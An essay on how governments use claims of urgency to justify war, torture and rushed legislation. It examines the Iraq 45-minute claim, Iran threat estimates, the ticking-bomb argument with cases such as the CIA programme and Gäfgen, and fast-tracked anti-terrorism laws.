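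Hutton reported in January 2004 and rejected the BBC's allegations. He allowed that Blair's wish for a strong dossier might have "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett and his colleagues to use firmer wording. But he decided that his terms of reference did not cover whether the intelligence was reliable or strong enough to justify military action, so clearing the government of lying did not show that the claim was sound. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the public learned at his hearings that the figure had only ever referred to battlefield weapons.

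Butler's committee could examine the intelligence itself, including reports that the JIC had rejected. It concluded that the JIC should not have used the figure, in its assessment or in the dossier, without explaining what it referred to. It suggested the staff could have written that a source had claimed some weapons might be deployable within 45 minutes, but that the type of weapon, the agent and the circumstances were unclear. The committee found no deliberate distortion, but it found that the dossier omitted the JIC's warnings about thin evidence and that its judgements went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence. It thought Blair had made matters worse by calling the intelligence "extensive, detailed and authoritative", as PBS (2004) reported.

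Butler had about five months for his review. In July 2004 he could report only that SIS now doubted one of the links in the chain between the sub-source and London. SIS withdrew the 45-minute report on 28 September 2004, eighteen months after the invasion. Scarlett told Chilcot that he had known of "a big question mark" over it since about May.

Chilcot's inquiry had seven years and far more documents, though the government could not find some of the original emails. It found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier or that anyone had improperly inserted intelligence into it. Its strongest criticism concerned the certainty of Blair's foreword, which said he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The intelligence had not done so, and the JIC should have told him. The Iraq Inquiry's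 *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* bases its conclusions on documents from the time, which answers the complaint that the inquiry judged officials with hindsight. When Chilcot presented the report in July 2016, he said that the government had expressed unjustified certainty in its judgements about the threat, and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat in March 2003.

### Whether officials believed an attack was near

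Blair's advisers had privately reached a similar view on imminence before the dossier came out. On 17 September 2002 Powell wrote to Scarlett that the draft "does nothing to demonstrate a threat, let alone an imminent threat". He thought the government should make clear at the launch that it did not claim to have evidence of an imminent threat. Desmond Bowen, a senior Cabinet Office official, wrote that the government had moved away from the idea that Britain was in imminent danger. Blair had reminded his staff that they needed to make the case for inspections, "not that he [Saddam] is about to launch a strike".

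These messages support the government in one respect. Blair's formal argument, that Iraq was defying the UN and inspectors had to go back, did not depend on an attack being days or minutes away. Campbell thought the foreword met Powell's point by setting out "the case I am making".

The draft said that Saddam would use chemical and biological weapons if he believed his regime was under threat. Powell called this "a bit of a problem" because it supported the argument that Britain would create the danger by attacking. The published text left out the condition, so readers were not told when the 45 minutes might start or who might be at risk.

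The case against Blair's government is incomplete under the definition of manufactured urgency. Nobody has shown that Blair knew what the figure measured, and he said he learned only after the war that it concerned battlefield weapons. That protects him from the charge of lying about it, but it means he put his name to the figure without finding out what it measured. The JIC's staff understood it but wrote an ambiguous sentence, and Hoon understood it but let the headlines stand. The result was close to what deliberate omission would have produced. In a reply to a parliamentary committee, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the government admitted only that its presentation of the figure "allowed speculation as to its exact meaning".

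### How much the figure mattered on 18 March 2003

Six months later, on 18 March 2003, the House of Commons approved military action by 412 votes to 149. An amendment stating that the case for war was not yet established had failed by 396 to 217, although 139 Labour members voted for it against their own government. The amendment would have passed if about 90 MPs had switched sides.

The figure probably swayed few MPs. Blair had mentioned it to Parliament on 24 September, but he left it out of his speech in March. He relied instead on stocks of anthrax and nerve agent that inspectors could not account for, on Iraq's defiance of the UN, and on the possibility that terrorists might obtain such weapons, which he called a "real and present danger". MPs had also had time to think about the evidence. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary who had resigned from the cabinet the day before, told them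 that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction "in the commonly understood sense of the term", meaning something that could hit a city. He thought it probably did have battlefield chemical munitions, a distinction he had worked out for himself and the dossier had left out.

The dossier as a whole is harder to dismiss. Chilcot's team concluded that the government had designed it to persuade Parliament and the public that action was urgently needed, and that ministers judged everything Iraq later did against its account of Iraq's weapons. When inspectors found almost nothing, ministers could read this as proof of concealment. Butler's committee was surprised that neither policy-makers nor the intelligence agencies re-examined the intelligence in early 2003, as the inspections kept producing negative results.

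No survey of MPs separates the effect of the 45-minute claim on their votes from that of party loyalty, France's opposition at the UN or the troops already in the Gulf. The claim probably helped to make Iraq seem an urgent problem in September, but had little separate effect by March. MPs had six months between the dossier and the vote, which was enough time to ask what the 45 minutes meant, but the government did not publish the answer until after the war.

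### Putting a scale on doubt

Butler's committee recommended that the JIC state any significant limits of the intelligence alongside its main judgements, and that the agencies review how they express uncertainty. British analysts now use a common scale, maintained by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an official who sets standards across government. Each phrase on the scale stands for a range of probability:

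| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10-20% |
| Unlikely | about 25-35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40-50% |
| Likely or probably | about 55-75% |
| Highly likely | about 80-90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% or more |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate, because analysts can rarely defend a difference of one or two percentage points. Analysts can also give a separate rating of low, moderate or high confidence to describe the quality of the evidence. They can judge an event likely with low confidence, for example when a single source with a good record reports it and nobody can check the report.

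These rules would have made it harder to change "may be able" to "are able" in three days without new evidence. They would not have fixed the main fault in the 45-minute claim, which was that it didn't specify which munitions it meant or where they would be used. An analyst could have written that Iraq was highly likely to have some munitions ready within 45 minutes, and the newspapers could have printed the same headlines. The scale covers how sure analysts are of a statement, so someone still has to check that the statement is clear.

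### The American estimate of October 2002

Two days after the dossier came out, President Bush repeated the British figure, saying that Iraq could launch a biological or chemical attack in as little as 45 minutes. George Tenet, the CIA's director, seems to have thought little of it, as the journalist Bob Woodward quotes him calling it the "they-can-attack-in-45-minutes shit". Butler's committee asked Tenet about this, but he resigned without answering.

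The more important American time figures concerned nuclear weapons and depended on conditions. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq could make a bomb within several months to a year if it obtained enough weapons-grade material from abroad. Without such material, it probably could not do so until 2007 to 2009. On 7 October Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that Iraq could have a nuclear weapon in less than a year if it managed to produce, buy or steal enough highly enriched uranium. He left out the longer estimate and warned that the final proof might come as a "mushroom cloud".

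There was a similar struggle over the nuclear timetable in the British dossier. The JIC thought Iraq could not make a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective, would need at least five years once they ended, and might need one to two years if it obtained material from abroad. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, had suggested that Iraq could do it within months of obtaining such material, though it thought this "not a high probability". The draft dossier of 16 September used the institute's "months" in its summary and left out the JIC's longer timetable. Here Campbell pressed for clarity, because ordinary readers would not see why Iraq would need five years without sanctions but only one or two by illegal means. The final dossier made clear that Iraq could not build a bomb while sanctions worked.

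Congress voted to authorise force on 10 and 11 October, within about ten days of receiving the estimate and more than five months before the invasion. Few members read the classified version in full. The estimate identified no window for a response that would have closed in October, though supporters of a quick vote could argue that showing resolve early strengthened the American position at the UN, where the Security Council agreed a tougher inspection regime in November. The authorisation stayed in law for more than two decades. In July 2004 all seventeen members of the Senate intelligence committee, nine Republicans and eight Democrats, endorsed a report that found most of the estimate's main judgements overstated or unsupported by the intelligence. The members disagreed about how far officials' public statements had affected the analysts' work.

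### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Claims that Iran is "weeks away" from a bomb have the same weakness as the 45-minute claim, because the phrase can refer to several steps. Enriching enough uranium for one weapon is the quickest. Building a working device takes longer, and fitting it to a missile takes longer still. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated that Iran could probably enrich enough uranium for a first device in less than a week, but also judged that Iran was almost certainly not producing nuclear weapons.

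Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader had not revived the programme he suspended in 2003. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. Four days later President Trump said he did not care what Gabbard had said and that Iran had been very close to having a weapon. His press secretary then said Iran could finish one within a couple of weeks if its leader gave the order. Gabbard also said Iran could do so within weeks to months "if they decide to finalize the assembly". On 22 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

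Gabbard's statements in March and June can both be true, since one concerned what Iran had decided and the other what it could do. The argument for striking is that a government with highly enriched uranium and a short path to a weapon might secretly decide to build one, leaving others almost no time to respond. This argument is serious, and stronger than the one about Iraq in 2002, because international inspectors had measured Iran's stockpile. But it depends on how likely such a decision was and whether anyone would detect it, and we can't learn either from an estimate of how long it would take to build a weapon.

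The claims about long-range missiles in 2026 had less support. On 28 February, announcing a much larger attack on Iran, Trump said that Iran was building missiles that "could soon reach the American homeland". In 2025 the DIA had published its view that Iran could have a usable intercontinental missile by 2035 if it decided to develop one. According to sources in *Trump has claimed Iran is building missiles* (Hansler, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026), recent assessments had not changed. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, would not say how soon Iran could have such missiles, only that it was on a path to having them "one day".

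Steve Witkoff, one of Trump's main negotiators, said that Iran was "probably a week away from having industrial-grade bombmaking material". His figure resembled the DIA's enrichment estimate from before the 2025 bombing. Within days Rubio acknowledged that Iran was "not enriching right now", so Witkoff was using a figure that had described the enrichment programme when it was still running.

Rubio also spoke of an "imminent threat" to American forces, explaining that Iran planned to attack them once Israel struck. American officials and lawmakers quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump's Case for War with Iran Faces Growing Scrutiny* said this threat depended on Israel or the United States attacking first. Pentagon briefers told congressional staff much the same, according to Inquisitr's *Pentagon Reveals Shocking Information Regarding Trump's Attack On Iran* (2026), which relays reporting by CNN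 and Politico. If so, the danger was real, but the governments that cited it largely controlled its timing. Powell had noticed the same problem in the British dossier.

Administration officials told reporters that they had new information about Iran's missile ambitions, partly from a cargo seized at sea in December, and argued that striking while Iran was weak was better than waiting until it came close to a weapon. Michael Singh, who worked on the Middle East in George W. Bush's White House, found the administration's explanations inconsistent and often inaccurate but did not think it had set out to mislead. Outsiders cannot judge the new information because the administration has not published it. American agencies could not always check what allies told them, either. *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump* (Banco, 2026) reported that Israel had sent several warnings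 over the previous year of Iranian plans to kill the president, none of which US intelligence could independently confirm.

On 2 March Trump said that the United States had been running out of time to deal with Iran, and that the operation could last four to five more weeks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that American strikes were still under way in July, when US analysts described the two countries as stuck between peace and war. Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported that by early September American assessments were that Tehran was determined to fight on.

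## The ticking-bomb argument for torture

The ticking-bomb argument starts from an invented case, unlike the claims about torpedo boats, battlefield shells and Iranian missiles, which people could eventually check against the evidence. Police have caught a man who planted a bomb in a crowded city. It will explode within hours, and he won't say where it is. Supporters argue that torturing him would be permissible if it would save hundreds of people, so torture is sometimes permissible. Some add that the law should allow it.

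Michael Walzer made the example famous among philosophers in his essay *Political Action* (1973). As Hall explains in *Torture & Ticking Bombs*, Walzer imagined a newly elected politician who must decide whether to order the torture of a rebel leader who knows where bombs are hidden. Walzer thought the politician should give the order while still believing that torture is "wrong, indeed abominable, not just sometimes, but always". He was asking whether good leaders must sometimes do wrong. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans used the example to argue about what interrogators should be allowed to do. Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, reported in 2002 that when he asked audiences whether they would support non-lethal torture in a ticking-bomb case, nearly everyone raised a hand. The legal philosopher David Luban quotes him in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*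 (2005), an essay attacking the argument.

### Six premises and how they hold up

For the imagined case to justify torturing a real prisoner, six things must be true:

1. An attack is certain unless someone stops it.
2. It is near.
3. The captive knows the fact that would stop it.
4. Torture will extract that fact in time.
5. Nothing else will.
6. The torture stays exceptional.

Henry Shue argued in *Torture* (1978) that the ticking-bomb example assumes too much. *Measuring Support for Torture*, a paper on opinion polls, quotes his list of its assumptions: the captive is the bomber and not just a suspect, he is not a disturbed man looking for attention, and the bomb's wiring works. Real interrogators usually only suspect that there is a plot and that the prisoner knows about it. The paper also quotes Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, who wrote that intelligence is rarely if ever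 good enough to show that a particular suspect knows of a particular imminent attack.

One of the closest real parallels is a 1995 case in the Philippines. Police there tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker, and his information helped to stop an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven American airliners and kill the Pope. Luban accepts this account but points out that the police had heard only of possible threats to the Pope. They beat and burned the man for weeks without knowing of any specific al-Qaeda plot, and were surprised that he survived. They could not have used the airliner plot to justify their decision to torture him, because they did not know about it at the time.

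The Philippine police also had weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a ticking bomb. The argument requires an attack too soon for slower methods to work but late enough for torture to work first. Hassner (2022), in *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture*, writes that torture sessions that yielded information have lasted weeks or months. Interrogators rely on isolation, disorientation and the fear of more pain, and afterwards have to check the answers against other sources. There is seldom time for any of this if a bomb will explode in an hour, and if it will explode in two months, there is time to try other methods. The bomber also knows when the bomb will explode, so he only has to hold out until then or send the police to the wrong building.

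Hall cites the neuroscientist Shane O'Mara, who argues that severe pain damages people's ability to retrieve memories and doubts that any technique can make a well-prepared captive talk quickly. The claim that torture never works is too strong, though. Hassner thinks it sometimes produces accurate fragments, which mostly confirm what interrogators already suspect. But in a ticking-bomb case, an interrogator who has no time to check an answer can't tell an accurate fragment from a lie.

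Interrogators can know that nothing else will work only if they have tried other methods or have good grounds for ruling them out. In the Philippine case, police had also seized a laptop containing details of the airliner plot, according to the American appeal judgment in *United States v. Yousef* (2003), which upheld the plot leader's conviction.

Torture may not stay exceptional even when the deadline is real. In Argentina's "Dirty War" of the 1970s and early 1980s, members of guerrilla cells fled once a comrade had been missing for forty-eight hours, so the military had two days to make a captive talk. Luban, drawing on studies of the period, writes that many of the torturers had qualms until priests reassured them. By the end, young officers were betting on whom they could kidnap to rape and torture.

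### What six probable premises add up to

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that each of the six premises is 80 percent likely to be true in some real case, and that they are independent, so that the truth of one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all six are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about 26 percent. With each premise at 90 percent the answer is about 53 percent, and each would have to be about 89 percent likely for the whole set to be as likely as a coin toss. Officials who check the premises one at a time, and reasonably find each of them probable, can therefore feel sure of a conclusion that is probably false.

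In real cases the six premises are not independent, so 26 percent is not an estimate for any actual prisoner. Good intelligence about a plot makes it more likely both that the attack is coming and that the police have the right man, which raises the combined probability. It could reach 80 percent if the premises were always all true or all false together. A short deadline makes torture less likely to work in time, which lowers the combined probability.

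A low chance of success also does not refute the argument for someone who judges acts only by their consequences. Fritz Allhoff, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the argument's leading supporters, defends it on utilitarian grounds in *Terrorism, Ticking Time-Bombs, and Torture* (2012). *The wrongs, harms, and ineffectiveness of torture* quotes him as holding that an act can be right "so long as the utilitarian calculus comes out right". On this view, uncertainty reduces the expected benefit of torture but does not show that torture is always wrong. A 26 percent chance of saving a thousand people would save about 260 lives on average, which many people would think enough to justify torture.

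Luban asks where such arithmetic stops. A one percent chance of saving a thousand lives is worth ten lives on average, so it would seem to justify torturing nine people. If one of fifty prisoners knows where Osama bin Laden is hiding and nobody knows which, interrogators would have reason to torture all fifty. If the bomber resists, they would have reason to torture his child in front of him. Allhoff's best answer is that a utilitarian counts all the consequences, including the suffering of people who know nothing and the danger of giving police such a power, and may well reject each of Luban's cases. But that defence depends on consequences that the imagined case leaves out.

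Vittorio Bufacchi and Jean Maria Arrigo attack the argument on this ground in *Torture, Terrorism and the State* (2006). They also argue that it fails on its consequences, because a state that wants torture to work must build institutions for it, and these do lasting damage to democracy. A defender can reply that the damage comes from running a torture programme and that a single desperate act needs no programme. But this reply weakens another premise, that torture would work in time. According to Hall, Shue argued in 2006 that untrained torturers are unlikely to be good at extracting information. Training people to torture would make it more likely to work in time but harder to keep exceptional.

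### From one imagined case to a standing rule

Luban thinks the example is so popular because an opponent of torture who admits that she would allow it in this one case has given up the claim that it is always wrong. After that, she is only bargaining about how large the danger must be. Scheppele similarly argues in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* that conceding the hypothetical moves the debate towards accepting torture as a sometimes legitimate tactic. The person who invents the case also chooses the size of the danger, and the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld notes that some versions set the death toll very high to make the argument more persuasive.

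Ordinary administration then turns permission for one case into a rule. Officials can't wait for certainty, so any rule has to specify how much suspicion is enough. Somebody has to learn the techniques, and a doctor has to keep the prisoner alive. The person who decides that a case is urgent enough outranks the person who carries out the torture. Luban, citing research on bureaucracies, argues that superiors avoid learning the details. At Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, intelligence officers told guards to make sure a prisoner "has a bad night".

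The meaning of "bomb" can change too. Interrogators usually want anything that might help to break up an organisation. They seldom want the location of a device. A defender of torture may answer that the organisation is itself the bomb. Luban replies that Japan could, on this reasoning, have justified torturing captured Americans during the Second World War for information that might have helped it to shoot down the plane carrying the atomic bomb to Hiroshima.

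In 1978, Shue could see no way to deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like the imagined one, but he wanted it to stay illegal so that anyone who used it would have to justify the act in court. Defenders of the argument can answer that philosophers often use artificial cases, and that one is enough to show that a prohibition is not absolute. That is a fair point about moral theory, and Shue's concession supports it. But it is little help in deciding what police should be allowed to do, because the law has to cover all the officials who wrongly believe they are facing the imagined case. Shue wrote that "artificial cases make bad ethics". Luban (2008), in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb*, reads this as a warning that some acts ought to remain unthinkable, and that treating them as puzzles weakens a restraint people need.

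Luban argues against torture as a practice by showing that torture programmes tend to spread, but this does not prove that a particular official would be wrong to use torture in a true emergency. His best evidence is historical, and someone who trusts a particular government's controls more than those of Argentina's generals will find it less convincing. British ministers seem to have kept the option open. Hall reports that Theresa May, Boris Johnson and other senior politicians invoked ticking bombs before a parliamentary committee to defend the possibility of authorising torture or other cruel treatment in some circumstances.

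### Would a warrant keep torture exceptional?

In *Why Terrorism Works* (2002), Dershowitz proposed "torture warrants", which would require a judge's approval before officials could torture a suspect. In *When torture is the least evil of terrible options* (Dershowitz, 2004), he limited them to non-lethal methods in extraordinary cases where it is relatively certain that a captured terrorist has information that would prevent an imminent attack. In *Warming Up to Torture* (Dershowitz, 2006), he wrote that he personally opposes torture, but that democracies have used it in extreme situations and will go on doing so whatever they say in public. If so, he argued, it's better for officials to apply openly and leave a record than to torture in secret and deny it. In *The Torture Warrant*, a reply to one critic, he complains that others have described him as giving torture a "thumbs up".

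Dershowitz's critics dispute his prediction as well as his remedy. Elaine Scarry, in *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz*, objects that a warrant would lift the prohibition on every act it covered, and that Dershowitz treats the public as morally impaired for hesitating. According to *Ticking Bombs and Torture Warrants* (2005), official approval would probably weaken the moral restraint that keeps torture rare, and the ticking-bomb argument either sets conditions too strict for any real case to meet or would also permit torture in many other cases.

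A torture warrant would also get little scrutiny, because a judge with an hour to decide would hear only the interrogators' account of the threat, the prisoner and the alternatives. An ordinary search warrant has the same weakness, but a court can later exclude the evidence or return the property, whereas it can't undo torture. Dershowitz could best reply that even a rushed application would make officials state their premises in writing, so an inquiry could test them afterwards. That is a real advantage over secrecy, but it depends on officials applying for a warrant at all, and on their telling the judge the truth when they want one.

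### Israel's "moderate physical pressure"

Israel tried something close to regulated coercion for twelve years. In 1987 a commission under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, found that interrogators from the domestic security service had for years used physical pressure and lied about it to the courts. The commission reasoned that interrogators could rely on the criminal defence of necessity, which excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. It recommended allowing "a moderate measure of physical pressure" under guidelines that it kept secret. It also loosened the ticking-bomb argument's premise that an attack must be near as it turned the argument into policy, asking what difference it made whether a bomb would explode in five minutes or five days.

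*Ticking Bombs and Torture Warrants* recounts that the government accepted the report and that moderate physical pressure was standard practice until 1999. Luban writes that by then interrogators were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives, and it is hard to believe that so many knew of a bomb about to go off.

In September 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled in *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. State of Israel* that the security service had no legal authority for its methods, which included violent shaking and forcing prisoners into painful positions. The judges held that necessity is a defence for a person on trial and cannot be the basis for general rules written in advance. They also rejected the routine use of moderate pressure. But they left the necessity defence available to individual interrogators, accepted that a danger could count as imminent even if the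 bomb would explode in days or weeks, and allowed the attorney general to set out when he would not prosecute.

Dershowitz criticised the ruling because it left the decision to the interrogator. Opponents of torture worried instead that an interrogator who expects to avoid prosecution has something close to permission. Still, the ruling shifted the risk to interrogators. Before 1999 they followed approved guidelines, but afterwards they had to break the law and hope that their explanation would convince a prosecutor.

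### The American memoranda and the CIA's twenty examples

According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, CIA lawyers cited the Israeli example in a draft memorandum of November 2001 as a possible basis for arguing that torture was necessary to prevent imminent harm when no other means existed.

On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, issued two memoranda on interrogation. Jay Bybee signed them, and John Yoo did much of the drafting. In one, they defined physical torture as pain as intense as that accompanying organ failure or death. The law professor David Cole, whom *Measuring Support for Torture* quotes, objected that no particular level of pain accompanies either. Bybee and Yoo also argued that necessity could excuse an interrogator who did commit torture, and that this defense grew stronger as officials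 became more certain that a prisoner had vital information and as an attack seemed more likely.

The other memorandum approved ten methods, including waterboarding, for a single prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, whom American forces and Pakistani police had captured in March 2002. The lawyers relied on the CIA's claims that he was withholding information about planned attacks and that intercepted "chatter" was at the level seen before September 11. They did not check these claims, and wrote that their advice would not necessarily apply if the facts were different. So the agency that wanted permission to use the methods also supplied the premise that the prisoner knew something vital.

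The CIA's timetable does not fit the claim that an attack was imminent. According to the Senate committee's report of December 2014, the agency kept Abu Zubaydah in isolation for 47 days that summer without questioning him, while officials settled which methods to use. It then waterboarded him at least 83 times in August, by its inspector general's count, though Hassner notes that other CIA sources put the number at one or about five. Abu Zubaydah never supplied the information about a coming attack on the United States that the CIA had said he was hiding, and his interrogators concluded that he did not have it.

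The committee also examined twenty of the most prominent successes the CIA had credited to these methods, and rejected the CIA's account of all twenty. In some, it found no connection between the success and anything a prisoner said under the methods. In the others, the information confirmed what the government already had from other sources, or the prisoner had given it before the CIA used the methods. Abu Zubaydah, for instance, had told FBI agents in April 2002 about José Padilla, whom the government accused of planning to set off a radioactive bomb. The CIA answered that Abu Zubaydah had already been deprived of sleep by then. Jarrett (2014), in *People's support for torture in "ticking time bomb scenarios"*, notes that, according to the committee's report, the CIA used the ticking-bomb scenario to defend its programme. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, said that its staff had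 found no real example of such a scenario.

In its formal response, the CIA admitted describing some of the examples inaccurately, but maintained that prisoners subjected to the methods had provided intelligence that helped stop plots and capture terrorists. It took no position on whether other methods would have produced the same information, which its director, John Brennan, called "unknowable". The committee's Republican minority also disputed the findings. The committee's staff had worked from millions of pages of documents without interviewing the officers involved. This is a serious gap, because those officers might have explained what particular cables left out.

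Even if Brennan was right, his answer is a weak defence of the ticking-bomb argument. The argument works only if officials know in advance, and quickly, that nothing else will work. If nobody could establish this years later with the full record, the interrogators could not have known it in 2002. The Justice Department withdrew its memorandum on the definition of torture in 2004.

### A real captive and a short window: Frankfurt, 2002

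On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, lured an eleven-year-old boy to his flat in Frankfurt and suffocated him. He then demanded a million euros from the boy's parents, as the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Case of Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). Police watched him collect the money on 30 September and arrested him that afternoon. They searched his flat and found half the ransom and a note planning the crime. He told them other people were holding the child in a hut by a lake.

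Police therefore had strong evidence that Gäfgen knew where the boy was, and good reason to think time was short. Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief, feared that the boy would die of hunger and cold if he was still alive. Early on 1 October he ordered a detective to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain and to arrange for it to be inflicted if the threat failed. The detective told Gäfgen that a specialist was on his way. After about ten minutes Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the boy, who had been dead since the day of the kidnapping.

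The case meets more of the premises than most. The captive did know the vital fact, and the threat got it out of him at once. But there was no longer any harm to prevent, though the police could not have known this. The premise that nothing else would work was never tested. Daschner's heads of department had repeatedly opposed the plan and proposed further questioning and a confrontation with the boy's family. He had first ordered the use of pain the evening before, so they had time to argue. The plan was also too elaborate to be a simple act of desperation. It called for a specially trained officer to arrive by helicopter and a police doctor who had agreed to supervise, and Daschner had also asked for a "truth serum".

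Daschner recorded his order in the police file the same day, as someone who expected to answer for it would. In December 2004 a Frankfurt court convicted both officers. It rejected the necessity defence because human dignity allows no exceptions or balancing, but it took into account their exhaustion and their concern for the child. It imposed suspended fines of €10,800 on Daschner and €3,600 on the detective. The court treated the act as illegal and weighed the reasons for it afterwards, which is close to what Shue had recommended in 1978.

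Gäfgen complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In June 2010 its Grand Chamber ruled, by eleven votes to six, that Germany had violated the ban on torture and inhuman treatment and, by the same margin, that his murder trial had been fair (ECHR Blog, *Gäfgen Grand Chamber Judgment*). The judges classed the threat as inhuman treatment, not torture (Human Rights Law Centre, *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment*), and thought the officers' punishment inadequate (*Gäfgen v. Germany [GC]* (2010)). Many Germans sympathised with Daschner. In *Gäfgen before the European Court of Human Rights*, Oette recalls that when a human rights group intervened in the case, members of the public accused it of protecting a child murderer.

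### How support changes when the premises weaken

Pollsters often word questions about torture as if the prisoner has information and torture will extract it. The Pew Research Center repeatedly asked Americans whether torture "to gain important information" could be justified, which implies that torture produces such information. A respondent who answers yes has approved torture under those assumptions, without having to say what should happen if either is false.

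Joseph Spino and Denise Cummins (2014) surveyed hundreds of people online and changed these assumptions one by one. According to Jarrett's summary of the study, support fell when people learned that torture probably wouldn't work or that other methods were available. It rose when the suspect was a terrorist or had planted the bomb himself. Beliefs about whether such a suspect was more likely to know where the bomb was did not explain this rise, so Spino and Cummins concluded that part of the support came from a wish to punish.

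Hassner ran two experiments in April 2021 with American adults from an online marketplace for paid tasks. In the first, 1,031 people read about a suspect who had information on a future attack and would be more likely to cooperate if the CIA kept him awake. Some also read a warning about the interrogation.

| What respondents read | Support for sleep deprivation |
|---|---|
| The basic case | 76% |
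| He probably won't reveal anything new | 74% |
| The interrogation might last a month | 60% |
| Both warnings | 64% |

Of the 701 people who estimated how long waterboarding would take to produce useful information, 87 percent said less than a week and only 5 percent said a month or more. In the second experiment, Hassner presented the basic case to 1,116 people, then told those who supported torture that the interrogation might last a month. Support fell from 76 to 46 percent.

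A month-long interrogation removes the urgency from the argument, but most people who turned against it gave a different reason. Of the 332 respondents whom Hassner asked why they had changed their minds, 61 percent said that a month was too long to deprive someone of sleep, 21 percent said that the interrogation could not prevent an attack that was happening soon, and 14 percent said that the information would be out of date.

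Hassner's finding that people disregarded the warning about poor information seems to conflict with Spino and Cummins, whose participants did respond to doubts about whether torture works. The wording may explain the difference. Hassner told people that the suspect could still help the CIA confirm its suspicions, and he suspects that this made torture sound at least somewhat useful. His scenario also involved sleep deprivation, which earlier polls found to be the least objectionable method, so support for harsher treatment might be lower throughout.

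Other experiments suggest that support for torture depends on who the prisoner is. OpenGlobalRights' *Is public opinion an effective constraint on torture?* describes an experiment about a driver who was stopped for a traffic violation and refused to identify himself. The researchers varied only his name. People were much more willing to let the authorities inflict severe pain on Ahmad Nazari than on William Shaw, though neither man was suspected of terrorism and there was no bomb. Blauwkamp, Rowling and Pettit (2018), in *Are Americans really okay with torture?*, found that mentioning terrorism raised support for torture and naming the methods lowered it.

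Hassner also asked the people who still supported a month of sleep deprivation what would most likely change their minds. Forty-nine percent chose learning that the suspect was not a terrorist, and only 6 percent chose learning that the attack would not happen soon. He urges caution about these answers, because they came at the end of a survey full of loaded questions and he did not vary the urgency of the attack. The answers still suggest that many supporters of torture in a ticking-bomb case care more about who the prisoner is than about how much time is left.

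## Anti-terrorism laws passed in days

In the imagined ticking-bomb case, one official decides and nobody has time to check him, whereas a legislature has several hundred members and a timetable that gives them time to check a proposal. The House of Lords Library's *Fast tracking legislation* lists the recommended minimum intervals for bills in Britain's upper chamber: two weekends before the first debate; fourteen days before the committee stage, when members go through the text clause by clause; fourteen more before the report stage if the bill is long and complex; and three sitting days before the final reading. Under the intervals set out by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, a bill should also spend at least four weeks in the House of Commons, which brings the total to about ten weeks.

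Governments ask for far less after a terrorist attack, or when a court threatens a power the police rely on. Legislators approved each of these four laws within days of receiving the final text.

| Law | What prompted it | Text introduced | Became law | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, UK | Birmingham pub bombings, 21 November 1974 | 27 November | 29 November | No vote on the bill as a whole |
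| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 23 October (final text) | 26 October | House 357 to 66, Senate 98 to 1 |
| Protect America Act, US | Secret court ruling, spring 2007 | 1 August | 5 August | Senate 60 to 28, House 227 to 183 |
| Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, UK | European court ruling, 8 April 2014 | 14 July | 17 July | Commons 449 to 33 |

### What a deadline removes

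The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) lists more than thirty bills that British governments had hurried through Parliament in about twenty years. One witness said these made up under five per cent of all bills. A fast-tracked bill still formally goes through every stage. But if the committee stage begins minutes after the opening debate, members can't redraft a clause overnight, and the specialist committees that normally advise them report too late to influence the bill. The chief clerk of the Commons said that on the quickest bills, the ability of outsiders to comment is "in practice non-existent".

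Officials also use these emergencies to pass measures they already wanted. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant who went on to chair the Iraq Inquiry, told the Lords committee that departments keep "one or two things from the back pocket" for such moments, and that the temptation to add them is almost irresistible. After the Omagh bombing of August 1998, Parliament returned from recess and passed a terrorism law in two days. Tony Blair told MPs that the government was taking the opportunity to enact long-held plans on conspiracies to commit crimes abroad. In 2009 the chief prosecutor for England and Wales knew of no prosecution that had used the law.

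Legislators find it hard to vote against an emergency terrorism law because another attack may come before they can vote again. Lord Baker, who as home secretary rushed a law on dangerous dogs through the Commons in 1991, asked the committee to suppose that he had waited and another child had died that July. He would have been blamed. Nobody blames a minister in the same way for a badly drafted clause that takes up the courts' time ten years later. Eric Metcalfe of JUSTICE, a legal campaign group, could not recall Parliament refusing, in the previous twenty or thirty years, a government's request to pass a law quickly.

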